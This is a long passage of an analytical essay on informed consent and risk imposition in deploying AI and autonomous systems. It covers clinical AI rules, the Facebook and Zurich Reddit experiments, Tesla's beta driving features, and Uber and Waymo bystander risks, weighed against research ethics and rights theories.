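The agreement dates from October 2025 and lasts twelve months, with one possible extension of up to twelve more. The pilot can operate under it in December 2026 only if the state has granted that extension. Utah has also approved three new pilots, for first prescriptions for acne, for refills, and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). Consent matters more for the acne pilot than for renewals, because a clinician has already judged that a renewed medicine suits the patient, but perhaps no one has done so for a first prescription.

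Utah's draft bill, meant for the 2027 legislative session, could make disclosure easier. As Nonalgorithmic explains, the bill sorts clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts within a protocol approved in writing, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without a clinician properly reviewing its output. If the bill passes, clinics could tell patients in one sentence which class of system they are dealing with. The draft has no bill number yet, and the state is still asking for comments.

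### Which rules require consent

The table shows what each rule gives patients, and its status in December 2026.

| Rule | Notice | Permission | Refusal | Review on request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | For AI-generated clinical messages that no provider has reviewed | No | No | No, only contact details for a human | In force |
| Texas SB 1188 | For diagnosis | No | No | No, but the practitioner must review AI-generated records | In force |
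| Texas HB 149 | For health care generally | No | No | No | In force |
| Illinois therapy law | For AI support in recorded or transcribed sessions | Yes, in the same sessions | Client can refuse the AI; no right to a session without it | No | In force |
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Explicit consent, unless another exception applies | Yes, by default | Yes, after consent or under a contract | In force |
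| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Yes | No | No | No, only an explanation | Start date in doubt |
| Utah's Doctronic agreement | Yes | Yes, but undefined | Yes, a physician instead | During the renewal | Needs an extension to continue |

California and Texas require only notice, as does the AI Act for people subject to listed high-risk systems. Where Illinois and the GDPR require consent, they meet the standard for it, since both demand specific, informed and voluntary agreement that the person can withdraw. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires permission, but whether that permission is informed depends largely on what the company chooses to tell people.

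None of these rules requires anyone to disclose a failure rate. The GDPR comes closest by requiring "meaningful information about the logic involved", but a clinic could explain a system's logic without revealing how often it misses disease. Illinois law gets stricter as AI does more in therapy, but American rules as a whole aren't strictest where a machine could do the most physical harm. A therapist in Illinois needs written consent before AI transcribes a session, while a surgeon in Texas can satisfy House Bill 149 with a link to a web page before a robot cuts into an eye. The cataract patient's right to be told which step the robot performs alone still comes mainly from the older duty to disclose material facts, and she may be able to enforce it only after an injury.

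## When a deployment is an experiment on people

Suppose the manufacturer of the cataract robot wants to know which of two software versions tears fewer membranes. It randomly assigns a version to each operation and compares the results after 1,000 patients. Our patient agreed to let the robot make the opening, but not to help the company compare its products. Research carries stricter consent rules than treatment, so if this is research, someone should have asked her about the comparison too. If the manufacturer had instead sent the newer version to every hospital at once, most people would have called it an update rather than an experiment, even though it would have exposed more people to untried software and taught the manufacturer less.

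### What the law counts as research

The Common Rule, the main American regulation on research with human subjects, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that only wants to improve its own product can say it isn't seeking generalisable knowledge, however methodical its tests are. Google, according to a 2014 article on the medical website KevinMD, ran 41 experiments to find which shade of blue made people more likely to click on advertisements. Tests like these typically fall outside the definition.

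A study can also meet the definition without being covered by the rule, which applies mainly to research that the federal government conducts or funds. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014), private companies are mostly exempt unless they make drugs, medical devices or biological products. President Clinton was among those who wanted to change this on moral grounds, but the consensus has been that covering all research on people would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce. Surgical robots are medical devices, so our patient has more protection than a social network user.

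The definition depends on what the investigators intend to do with the results. Two people could face the same danger from the same software, and only one would count as a research subject, because only one of the companies deploying it planned to publish.

### Risks that only use can reveal

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) defines a technology as experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits straightforwardly from that experience, regardless of anyone's intentions. A new bridge of a familiar design isn't experimental, but Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, was when Google introduced it. The same technology can be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but they have very little experience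 of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

Autonomous cars have a similar problem of scale. *Autonomous Cars as Social Experiment?* (Oxford University Press) points out that a few of them may be quite safe among human drivers, but that this doesn't show what will happen when most cars are autonomous and their sensors might interfere with one another. A cataract robot that has performed eight operations is experimental by van de Poel's definition, even if nobody is studying it.

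Van de Poel thinks that requiring informed consent from everyone affected, as Martin and Schinzinger had proposed in a 1983 textbook on engineering ethics, fits new technology badly. It can be very hard to identify everyone a technology might affect, requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, and the information they would need may not exist yet. He offers sixteen conditions instead. Developers should exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks before they involve the public, expand gradually, monitor the results, be willing to stop, and compensate people for irreversible harm. People must be informed and able to withdraw, but a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment.

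These objections are much weaker for a surgical patient. The surgeon knows who she is, and if she refuses, other patients can still choose the robot. Missing information isn't decisive either. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn argue in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (2016) that it calls for open discussion of what nobody knows rather than giving up on consent. Van de Poel's framework therefore gives a good reason to look beyond individual consent when a risk is collective, but it doesn't excuse a company from asking people it can easily ask.

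Consent to a technology may also have to cover more than consent to medical treatment does. In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) argues that patients seldom question the aim of medicine, whereas people often dispute whether a new technology is needed. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Someone asked to help test a company's autonomous system might likewise want to know whether it is meant to make her safer or to cut staff costs.

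### Millar and Heppner's three principles

During the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody proposed testing the safety of vaccines by releasing them to the public and seeing what happened. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, ask why companies may do this with AI. They call a technology safety-critical if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, whether or not it malfunctions. That covers social media algorithms as well as automated driving. They propose three principles from medical research as a minimum for public tests:

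1. Informed consent: testers tell people that they are the subjects of an experiment, describe its nature and purpose, explain the foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out.
2. Standard of care: testers leave existing safeguards in place. Uber broke this principle when it switched off a Volvo's emergency braking system on a test car that later killed a pedestrian.
3. Adverse event reporting: companies report the harms their systems cause, so that testing can stop if harm passes an agreed threshold and future subjects can learn the risks.

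Millar and Heppner don't ask for randomised trials, and they leave open whether the principles should be law or only good practice. Their consent principle is weaker than its name suggests, because it gives people a chance to opt out instead of asking their permission. A test that begins unless someone objects will include everyone who missed the message, which medical research would rarely allow. The other two principles don't depend on anybody's agreement, so they protect people the testers cannot ask.

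### Facebook and the news feed

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their feeds. For some users, each friend's post that contained a positive word had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden each time they viewed the feed. For others, the same happened to posts with negative words, and control groups had posts hidden at random. The posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages. When Facebook hid positive posts, users wrote about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words in every ten thousand.

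Facebook told none of these people about the experiment. The researchers wrote in their 2014 paper that users had agreed to the company's Data Use Policy when they joined, "constituting informed consent for this research". But the privacy group EPIC pointed out that the policy in force during the experiment did not mention research. Facebook added the word in May 2012, four months later. Vincent (2014) reported in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* that the company maintained users had consented through its policy, whether or not the policy used that word.

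The later wording of Facebook's policy would have done little to establish consent. It listed research among the purposes for which Facebook could use information it received from users. That covers analysing what someone has written, but not altering what she reads to see whether her mood changes. Users also had to accept the whole policy or go without an account.

Facebook's best defence of the experiment is that it filtered the feed anyway. No user could expect to see every post, the company was always adjusting its ranking, and the measured effects were tiny. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* notes that scholars disagree about the study, and that one of them, Meyer, urges scientists to do more like it. It does seem odd to object to a week of measured filtering and accept years of filtering whose emotional effects nobody measures. However, users had reason to think that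 Facebook was choosing posts to interest them. A reasonable person might accept that and still refuse to let a company test whether it could make her gloomier. The small average effect is only partly reassuring, because the Facebook paper's only stated condition for selection was that people viewed the site in English, which would not have excluded people who were already depressed.

Cornell's ethics board did not review the experiment, on the grounds that Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes, although the paper lists both Cornell researchers among the experiment's designers. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that publishing the paper had been appropriate. But he expressed concern that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed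 consent and allowing people to opt out.

As KevinMD observes, there would have been no controversy if Facebook had worked out how to manipulate emotions only for its own use. A rule that applies only to research seeking general knowledge therefore gives companies a reason to keep what they learn to themselves, which leaves their users worse off. Weeks after the Facebook controversy, the dating site OkCupid admitted that it had tested its matching algorithm by lying to users about how compatible they were with potential dates. According to MediaPost, the law professors Grimmelmann and Henry argued that both companies had broken a 2002 Maryland law that requires researchers to obtain informed consent.

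### Covert persuasion on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers had no product to improve, so this was clearly research. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. For each post, language models wrote sixteen candidate replies and another model picked the best one. In some conditions, the researchers also had AI infer the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts and tailor the reply to those traits.

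In 43 per cent of the comments, the AI included a claim to a personal identity or experience. It posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. Because a human approved each step, the system had fairly low autonomy, but the approval did not prevent the deception.

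The researchers didn't inform the users, the moderators or Reddit beforehand. Yet they told the AI that the users had "provided informed consent" and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to the user-profiling prompt quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

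The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was making formal legal demands. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first declined to block publication, saying that the study was important and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". The researchers then decided not to publish, and the ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities in advance.

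Low risk is a weak defence here. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* that study participants provide a service, so they are entitled to hear about the risks even when these are low. The researchers' stronger argument was that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and they are right that a "written by AI" label would have changed the result. American rules let a review board waive consent for a minimal-risk study that researchers couldn't practicably do without the waiver.

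But people can agree in advance to some concealment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment on covert AI persuasion in which participants gave informed consent at the start, after hearing that they might encounter persuasive information. They knew roughly what to expect, but not when. The Zurich team could have invited forum members to volunteer for a period in which some replies might come from AI. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary users, which would have made the results less realistic. That is a real drawback, but it falls on the researchers, and it doesn't entitle them to have an AI pose as a rape victim to someone who came to talk to people.

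### Driver assistance sold as "beta"

Software companies call a program "beta" when it is nearly ready and they want many people to try it in real conditions. Millar and Heppner found the label throughout the automated driving sections of Tesla's 2023 owner's manual, and note that most of these features had been in beta since their introduction. By Tesla's own description, its customers were testing these features on public roads.

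These drivers knew more than the Facebook and Reddit users did. They chose to buy the car and switch on a feature labelled "beta". Whether that amounts to consent depends on what they understood. Millar and Heppner doubt that drivers knew they were taking part in a test, and cite evidence that the drivers had no formal training. They also cite research in which drivers using assistance took their eyes off the road 33 per cent more, and sometimes stopped paying attention for 45 seconds or longer. In 45 seconds, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 1.25 kilometres. A driver who doesn't know that the software may make her less attentive hasn't understood the main risk.

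Buying something can be a form of consent to its risks, but Spruit and colleagues argue that the quality of that consent depends on the relationship between the buyer and the producer. A surgeon can see that a patient looks confused and explain again, whereas a carmaker never meets most of its drivers and profits if they agree. A licence agreement doesn't solve this problem, and Millar and Heppner think today's agreements fall short of informed consent. Pedestrians and other drivers on the same roads haven't signed any agreement.

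By mid-2023, regulators' data linked Tesla's systems to 736 crashes since 2019, 17 of them fatal. The total for all manufacturers was 807 crashes involving automation, and Subaru was second with 23. Without data on miles driven and a comparison with similar drivers, these counts can't show that the software made driving more dangerous. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. The following year, it replaced "beta" with "supervised" in the name of its most advanced system. The new name describes the driver's job better but no longer indicates that the software may be unfinished.

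Tesla's tests probably aren't research under the Common Rule, since the company runs them to improve its software rather than to produce generalizable knowledge. They fit van de Poel's definition much better, at least when a new version drives so differently that the record of earlier versions no longer applies.

### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

European law requires people's consent for some product tests, even if the company never publishes anything about them. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them or putting them into service. Article 61 requires the company to first get informed consent from every test subject, and to date and document it. Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, but those are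 in a different chapter.

Before a company tries out software that ranks job applicants, it must tell each applicant the nature and aims of the test, any possible inconvenience, the conditions and expected duration, how to ask for the software's decision to be reversed or disregarded, and whom to contact. It must also tell her that she may refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being penalized, and that she can have her personal data deleted if she withdraws. An applicant who fears she will be rejected for the job if she refuses isn't consenting freely, so the company would need to convince her that she won't be.

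The list in Article 61 mentions inconvenience but not risks or failure rates. The Act's definition of informed consent partly makes up for this, because it requires that people be told about every aspect of the test relevant to their decision. A company that followed only the list could easily leave out how often the software is wrong.

Consent is one of several conditions. The company also needs a testing plan and the approval of a national authority, although in many cases no reply within 30 days counts as approval. Qualified people must oversee the test, which can last up to six months and be extended once for six more. They must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions, which would rule out an incision. Only law enforcement may test without consent, and only if asking for it would make the test impossible, neither the test nor its outcome harms the subjects, and their personal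 data is deleted afterwards.

These articles would probably not have covered any of the three cases above. They apply to a list of uses that includes hiring, credit, emergency triage and influencing elections, but not ranking a news feed or changing strangers' opinions in general. Cars and medical devices have their own legislation, which includes consent rules for clinical investigations of devices.

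The more serious gap is that Article 61 stops requiring consent once the system is on the market, even though hardly anything more is known about the system on the first day of sale than on the last day of testing. A company could even avoid the consent requirement by testing less and selling sooner, if its system could pass the checks required for sale.

### Whether every product is an experiment

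Makers learn something from every product. A baker who changes a recipe and watches the sales is, in a loose sense, doing research on people, and nobody thinks he needs signed consent forms. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* raises this objection to Grimmelmann's reading of Maryland law, arguing that it would make very basic tests and modifications legally risky in all sorts of industries.

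It would be strange if a company owed people less because its product launch had no control group. Patients who receive an untried robot without any comparison run the same risk as trial subjects, and later patients learn less from what happens to them. Some philosophers would say that most product launches aren't experiments, and they may well be right about the word. *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to a collection on the subject, describes how Hansson separates scientific experiments from mere observation, and how Kroes argues that the scientific idea of control loses its usual meaning once a technology is in use in society.

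Another answer is that calling a launch an experiment means taking on duties. According to *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, the word implies that those running the launch aim to learn from it and can stop or adjust it, and that those affected can withdraw. This is a good account of how a company should behave, but it doesn't identify which launches carry these duties, and a careless company could avoid them by not using the word.

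Van de Poel's own answer is that a familiar bridge differs from Google Glass, but *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* concedes that even a new bridge may be experimental to some degree. A difference of degree can still support a rule if something fixes the cut-off, and medical law already has a candidate in materiality. Under that test, no reasonable person would care which shade of blue Google showed her, or that a baker was counting his sales, but many would care that a company was trying to lower their spirits, or that the rape victim arguing with them was a program. The objection treats these cases alike because somebody learned something in each, but people complain about what was done to them in order to learn it.

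For physical risks, whether a deployment counts as an experiment can depend on the system's record. Our surgeon tears the membrane in about 1 operation in 200. The robot would need roughly 600 operations in a row without a tear before anyone could say, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was lower. Until its record supports that comparison, each patient is helping to find out whether the robot is safer than the surgeon, and the surgeon should tell her so and ask whether she is willing. This applies whether the manufacturer assigns the versions at random or sends the new one to every hospital overnight.

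## Bystanders who never agreed

A driver who switches on a "beta" feature has agreed to some of its risks, but the people outside the car haven't. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator whose job was to watch the road was streaming a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

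The operator was the only person in the car, and she had agreed to be there. Her agreement may have given Uber permission to expose her to the software's mistakes, but it couldn't extend to Herzberg, because people can give up only their own claims when they consent. A patient who agrees to eye surgery gives up her claim against that cut, but she can't give up the claim of the patient in the next bed. For the same reason, telling passengers more about the risks doesn't give a company permission to impose those risks on pedestrians.

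Herzberg did not consent to the risk by stepping into the road, even though she presumably knew that cars can hit people. Crossing a road doesn't give anyone permission, and people who need to reach the other side have no practical way to withhold it. Where she crossed may affect who was at fault, but not whether she consented.

### A car that is safer on average

Driverless cars have improved much since then, and their obvious defence is that they endanger bystanders less than human drivers do. By June 2026, Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo (2026) puts the reduction at 93 per cent for injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent for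 those involving cyclists, and estimates that its cars have prevented 841 injury crashes. An 82 per cent reduction and 841 prevented crashes imply that roughly 185 injury crashes did happen, regardless of who was at fault.

Independent researchers have found much the same. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The rate for all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower overall, 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't disclose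 their mileage, so pedestrians who encounter those companies' cars have no comparable evidence about their safety.

The record is also weaker for deaths than for injuries. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so one would expect only about three in the distance Waymo has covered. According to a 2016 paper that Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

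Schneier also sets out two comparisons between driverless cars and medicine. A neurosurgeon argues that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment is clearly working, because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo, and that cities should expand driverless cars for the same reason. A writer on the technology replies that regulators would have halted a drug trial that caused so many deaths. This reply is weak as it stands, since people die in many drug trials and what matters is whether more of them die on the drug than off it. But both comparisons leave out the fact that patients in a drug trial volunteered for it.

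When a driverless car replaces a human driver and lowers a pedestrian's own risk, it's hard to see what she has to complain about, even though she never agreed to it. A cataract robot that is safer than the surgeon still needs the patient's permission, but the patient can the decline both and keep her cataract. The pedestrian has no such option, because if driverless taxis stay away, human drivers who never asked her either will go on endangering her, and probably more.

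That answer depends on the car replacing a human driver. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the taxi adds risk to the street. At Waymo's crash rates, taxis would have to drive about 5.6 times the human-driven miles they replaced before they caused more injury crashes overall, and about 14 times before they caused more involving pedestrians. This is therefore a small worry for Waymo, but it would be a larger one for a company whose cars were only slightly safer than human drivers.

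Whether deployment without bystanders' consent is justified also depends on whose risk has fallen. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Potter also mentions a video of a Waymo trying to get past a police traffic break. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then stopped freeway driving everywhere, including the five areas listed in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

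Waymo already knew about the problem and had issued a recall in June because its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car avoiding another hazard could have driven towards the people working in the zone.

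A road worker can fairly object that the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes doesn't measure her own risk, because it is an average over 271 million miles, most of them nowhere near a road crew. Human drivers crash into work zones too, and nobody has published a comparison that shows whether Waymo's cars are worse there. California's order roughly distinguished between driving settings in this way, closing the freeways to Waymo but letting its cars keep running on city streets.

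### How research ethics treats bystanders

Medical research can also endanger people who never agreed to take part. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease, and the volunteers may infect others. Steel (2026) writes in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that American standards set no specific limit on the risks a study may impose on non-participants and don't require their consent. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that because the federal rules mention only risks to research subjects, some writers have questioned whether ethics boards should consider risks to anyone else. Others reply that researchers should avoid harming anyone, including people outside the study.

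The reply seems right, because current rules give the volunteer an explanation, a consent form and the right to leave at any time, but give none of these to her flatmate, who matters just as much morally.

Volunteers infected in a proposed Zika virus trial might have passed the virus to others through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes. Because of this risk and how little was known about the virus, the US National Institutes of Health asked an expert panel whether such a trial could be ethical. The agency put the trial on hold, according to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*. Members of the panel later wrote in *Bystander risk social value and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) that much existing regulation deals poorly with bystanders. The panel's standard was that researchers must reduce the risk to bystanders to near zero, because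 third parties "generally cannot know about, protect themselves from, or consent to risks".

Researchers can sometimes meet the "near zero" standard for risk to bystanders. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings* (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020) describes strict biosafety procedures and keeping volunteers on a ward while they are contagious, which is hard on the volunteers. A carmaker can test on a closed track for a while, but eventually its cars have to drive among people. If the standard applied to all the risk a car creates, no car could meet it, including one that would save lives. It makes more sense to apply it to the risk a car adds. A driverless taxi that replaces a worse human driver would then pass easily, but one that makes a road crew's closure more dangerous may fail.

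A different standard allows risks no greater than those of ordinary life. Ethicists have developed it mainly for research on children, who can't give informed consent either. Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, argues that daily risks are justifiable because they are part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and our ability to pursue meaningful lives. A parent who lets a child cycle to school makes this kind of trade-off. The argument less clearly applies to a bystander, because the trade-off should serve her own ability to pursue a meaningful life, and a company's road test may not do that.

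Another problem with the ordinary-life standard is that ordinary life can be very dangerous. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* notes that the standard would seem to let researchers expose children in a war zone to enormous risks, and that South Africa's research council therefore refers to daily life "in a stable society". Roads present a milder version of the problem. Drivers in the United States killed more than 7,000 pedestrians in 2023, or about 1 person in 46,000. A company that added a risk of that size would impose no more risk than pedestrians already face, but it would double their chance of being killed on the road, and a second company could then add the same amount again.

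Experts disagree about whether a small extra risk matters less where the danger is already high. Some of the scientists and ethicists interviewed by Jamrozik and Selgelid thought one more infection was negligible where the disease was already widespread. Others thought people there might see every additional case as significant. Jamrozik and Selgelid caution against treating high background risk as permission to add more when it reflects an injustice. The same caution could apply to a neighbourhood whose streets are dangerous because nobody built pavements.

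Under a looser test in American injury law, people may impose risks that are reasonable in the circumstances. The test suits driving, since courts already judge drivers by it. But a company can't learn from it in advance which risks are reasonable.

### Why a company can't simply ask everyone

If bystanders matter as much as patients, perhaps companies should ask for their consent too. People have proposed this for engineering projects, land-use planning and business decisions. The first of the usual objections is that companies can't identify everyone they would need to ask. A taxi company can't list everyone who will stand near its cars next year, because they will include tourists, commuters from other towns and people who haven't moved to the city yet.

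The next objection is that informed consent gives each person a veto. Suppose a company needs the agreement of 10,000 people, and each of them independently has only a 0.1 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that they all agree is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or 0.0045 per cent. About one such proposal in 22,000 would go ahead. Even with 693 people, the chance of unanimous agreement is only one half, and a taxi service in Los Angeles affects millions. Steel adds that research participants may withdraw whenever they like. If bystanders had the same right, one resident who changed his mind on a Tuesday could stop the whole fleet.

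Vetoes can also conflict. In Steel's example, driving out slightly raises the risk to a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly raises the risk that the floor collapses on the neighbour downstairs. If both people refuse, neither option is allowed. Driverless taxis may well create the same conflict. Honouring a patient's refusal of surgery imposes nothing on anyone else, but honouring one resident's refusal of driverless taxis means her neighbours have to go on living with human drivers, and some of them would have chosen the taxis because they are safer.

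A less familiar objection is that asking for consent gives people the wrong kind of influence, because they can only accept or reject a finished proposal. Residents might accept driverless taxis but want them to go slowly near schools, or to stay off the freeway until they can recognise a road crew. To get conditions like these, residents need to help draw up the plan before it is finished.

Uber could ask its safety operators for consent, and Waymo can ask its passengers, but no company can ask every pedestrian, so requiring individual consent can't give pedestrians the protection they lack.

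### The paralysis problem

Even without asking everyone for consent, one could hold that each person has a right not to be put at risk. This seems a natural extension of the right not to be harmed. Taken literally, it would forbid driving to work, frying food in a block of flats, and visiting a friend when you might be coming down with a cold. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that this problem seems fatal to the right unless someone can say which level of risk matters morally.

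Denying that there is any such right, and allowing every risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms, is the simplest solution, but it would let a company seriously endanger a few road workers as long as enough passengers got home five minutes sooner. The workers would have no special ground for complaint.

By ordinary judgment, exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if it causes no harm, though some philosophers doubt this. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still wronged the people he passed. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, describes Stephen Perry's argument that a risk is not itself an injury. In Perry's example, workers breathe in a toxin that makes a quarter of them ill. Each worker either has the characteristics that let the toxin harm him or doesn't, so the figure of 25 per cent describes the group and our ignorance about its members, not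 an extra injury to each worker. Perry still thinks that exposing people to a risk can infringe their rights.

Steigleder's solution balances two rights. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to do things that put others at some risk. People may go ahead with a risky activity if a general ban would take too much freedom from those who do it. But if a general permission would do too much damage to the people exposed, anyone who imposes the risk needs a sufficient reason. Carrying a ladder down a busy street is plausibly an example of the first case, and storing explosives in a flat an example of the second.

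A taxi fleet is harder to classify. A person who may never drive, cook or carry a ladder can barely live a life of her own, but a company that can't run its fleet loses only business. Its passengers' freedom to travel also matters, though they usually have other ways to get around. It therefore seems fair to put the fleet on the second side and ask the company to justify running it. The proposals that follow differ on what would justify it.

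### Setting a threshold

One proposal is that a risk violates nobody's rights if it is below some level, say one in a million. This would allow the risks of ordinary life and forbid Russian roulette.

It's difficult to say whether the risk threshold should apply to each ride or to the whole fleet. If Waymo's cars have had about 185 injury crashes in 271 million miles, or roughly one every 1.5 million miles, a five-mile ride has about a 1 in 290,000 chance of injuring anybody. The chance that it injures a particular pedestrian on the route is far smaller. Nearly every ride would fall below any threshold, so if the threshold applies to each ride, the company wrongs nobody, however large its fleet grows. Yet it gives more than half a million rides a week, which at that rate would mean one or two injury crashes weekly. The threshold also requires a risk figure for a particular person, and that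 figure depends on whom one compares her with, as the pit bull's owner found.

A threshold also doesn't account for why someone imposes the risk. A man shouldn't point a gun with a million chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pull the trigger for fun, even though the risk is tiny. But it is acceptable for an ambulance driver to impose a much larger risk on other people to get a patient to hospital.

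A company that relied on a risk threshold would have to measure the risk its whole fleet poses over a year to the people most exposed, such as road crews. Someone other than the company would have to set the threshold. A threshold is useful as a first check because it identifies the worst cases before anyone argues about benefits.

### Paying for the risk

Under another proposal, the right is not absolute, and a company may infringe it for a good reason but then owes compensation. Holm argues that this approach, like the threshold, faces serious practical problems.

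Compensating bystanders for the risk itself raises several problems. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. If a fleet of driverless taxis gives each of a city's million residents a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying each year, the company would owe each of them $52 a year, including those its taxis never hit. On the same principle, human drivers would owe their neighbours money. And if human drivers had previously exposed each resident to a 1 in 50,000 chance, switching to the safer taxis would be worth $208 a year to each resident, who would then arguably owe the company money.

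Paying only the people who get hurt is more practical. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death. That was better than making them fight for years, but nobody could compensate Herzberg herself. Requiring only payment afterwards would also let a rich company leave a known fault in place whenever settlements cost less than repairs.

Compensation makes more sense as a supplement. A deployer should pay injured bystanders promptly, without making them prove what went wrong in software they have never seen, and should carry enough insurance to cover a fault that injures many people at once. Unlike passengers, bystanders can't consider the company's terms beforehand, which is a reason to treat them more generously.

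### Hypothetical consent and fair exchange

Perhaps it's enough that bystanders would have agreed if someone had been able to ask them. Doctors reason a little like this when they treat an unconscious patient in an emergency. They can't ask her, and nearly everyone in her position would want treatment.

But hypothetical consent no longer applies when there is evidence of what the patient actually wants. A surgeon may not override a competent refusal because a reasonable person would have said yes. Some pedestrians object to driverless cars, and telling them that a reasonable person would agree doesn't answer their objection. Hypothetical consent doesn't give permission as actual consent does. When we say that a reasonable person would accept a risk, we mean that there are good reasons to accept it, so we might as well discuss those reasons.

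Even so, the question is useful because a deployer would have to answer it with reasons that count from the pedestrian's point of view. One such reason is that her street will be safer. A company whose best reason is that it needs to launch before its competitor should not be testing on her street.

The idea of fair exchange justifies imposing risks by what actually happens between people. When two drivers pass each other, each imposes a small risk and gains the freedom to travel, so neither takes advantage of the other. Unlike a threshold, this explains why it matters what people get in return. It works less well for someone who can't afford a car, since she faces the risks that drivers impose but imposes almost none herself.

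The idea is even harder to apply to a company, which doesn't face the risks that pedestrians do. Uber moved its test cars to Arizona at the end of 2016, after California revoked their registrations. The people of Tempe then bore the risks of a technology whose benefits, if they came, would have gone mainly to Uber's shareholders and to passengers all over the world. In 2020 Uber sold its self-driving division without having launched a driverless service, so Herzberg and her neighbours got nothing in exchange for the risk.

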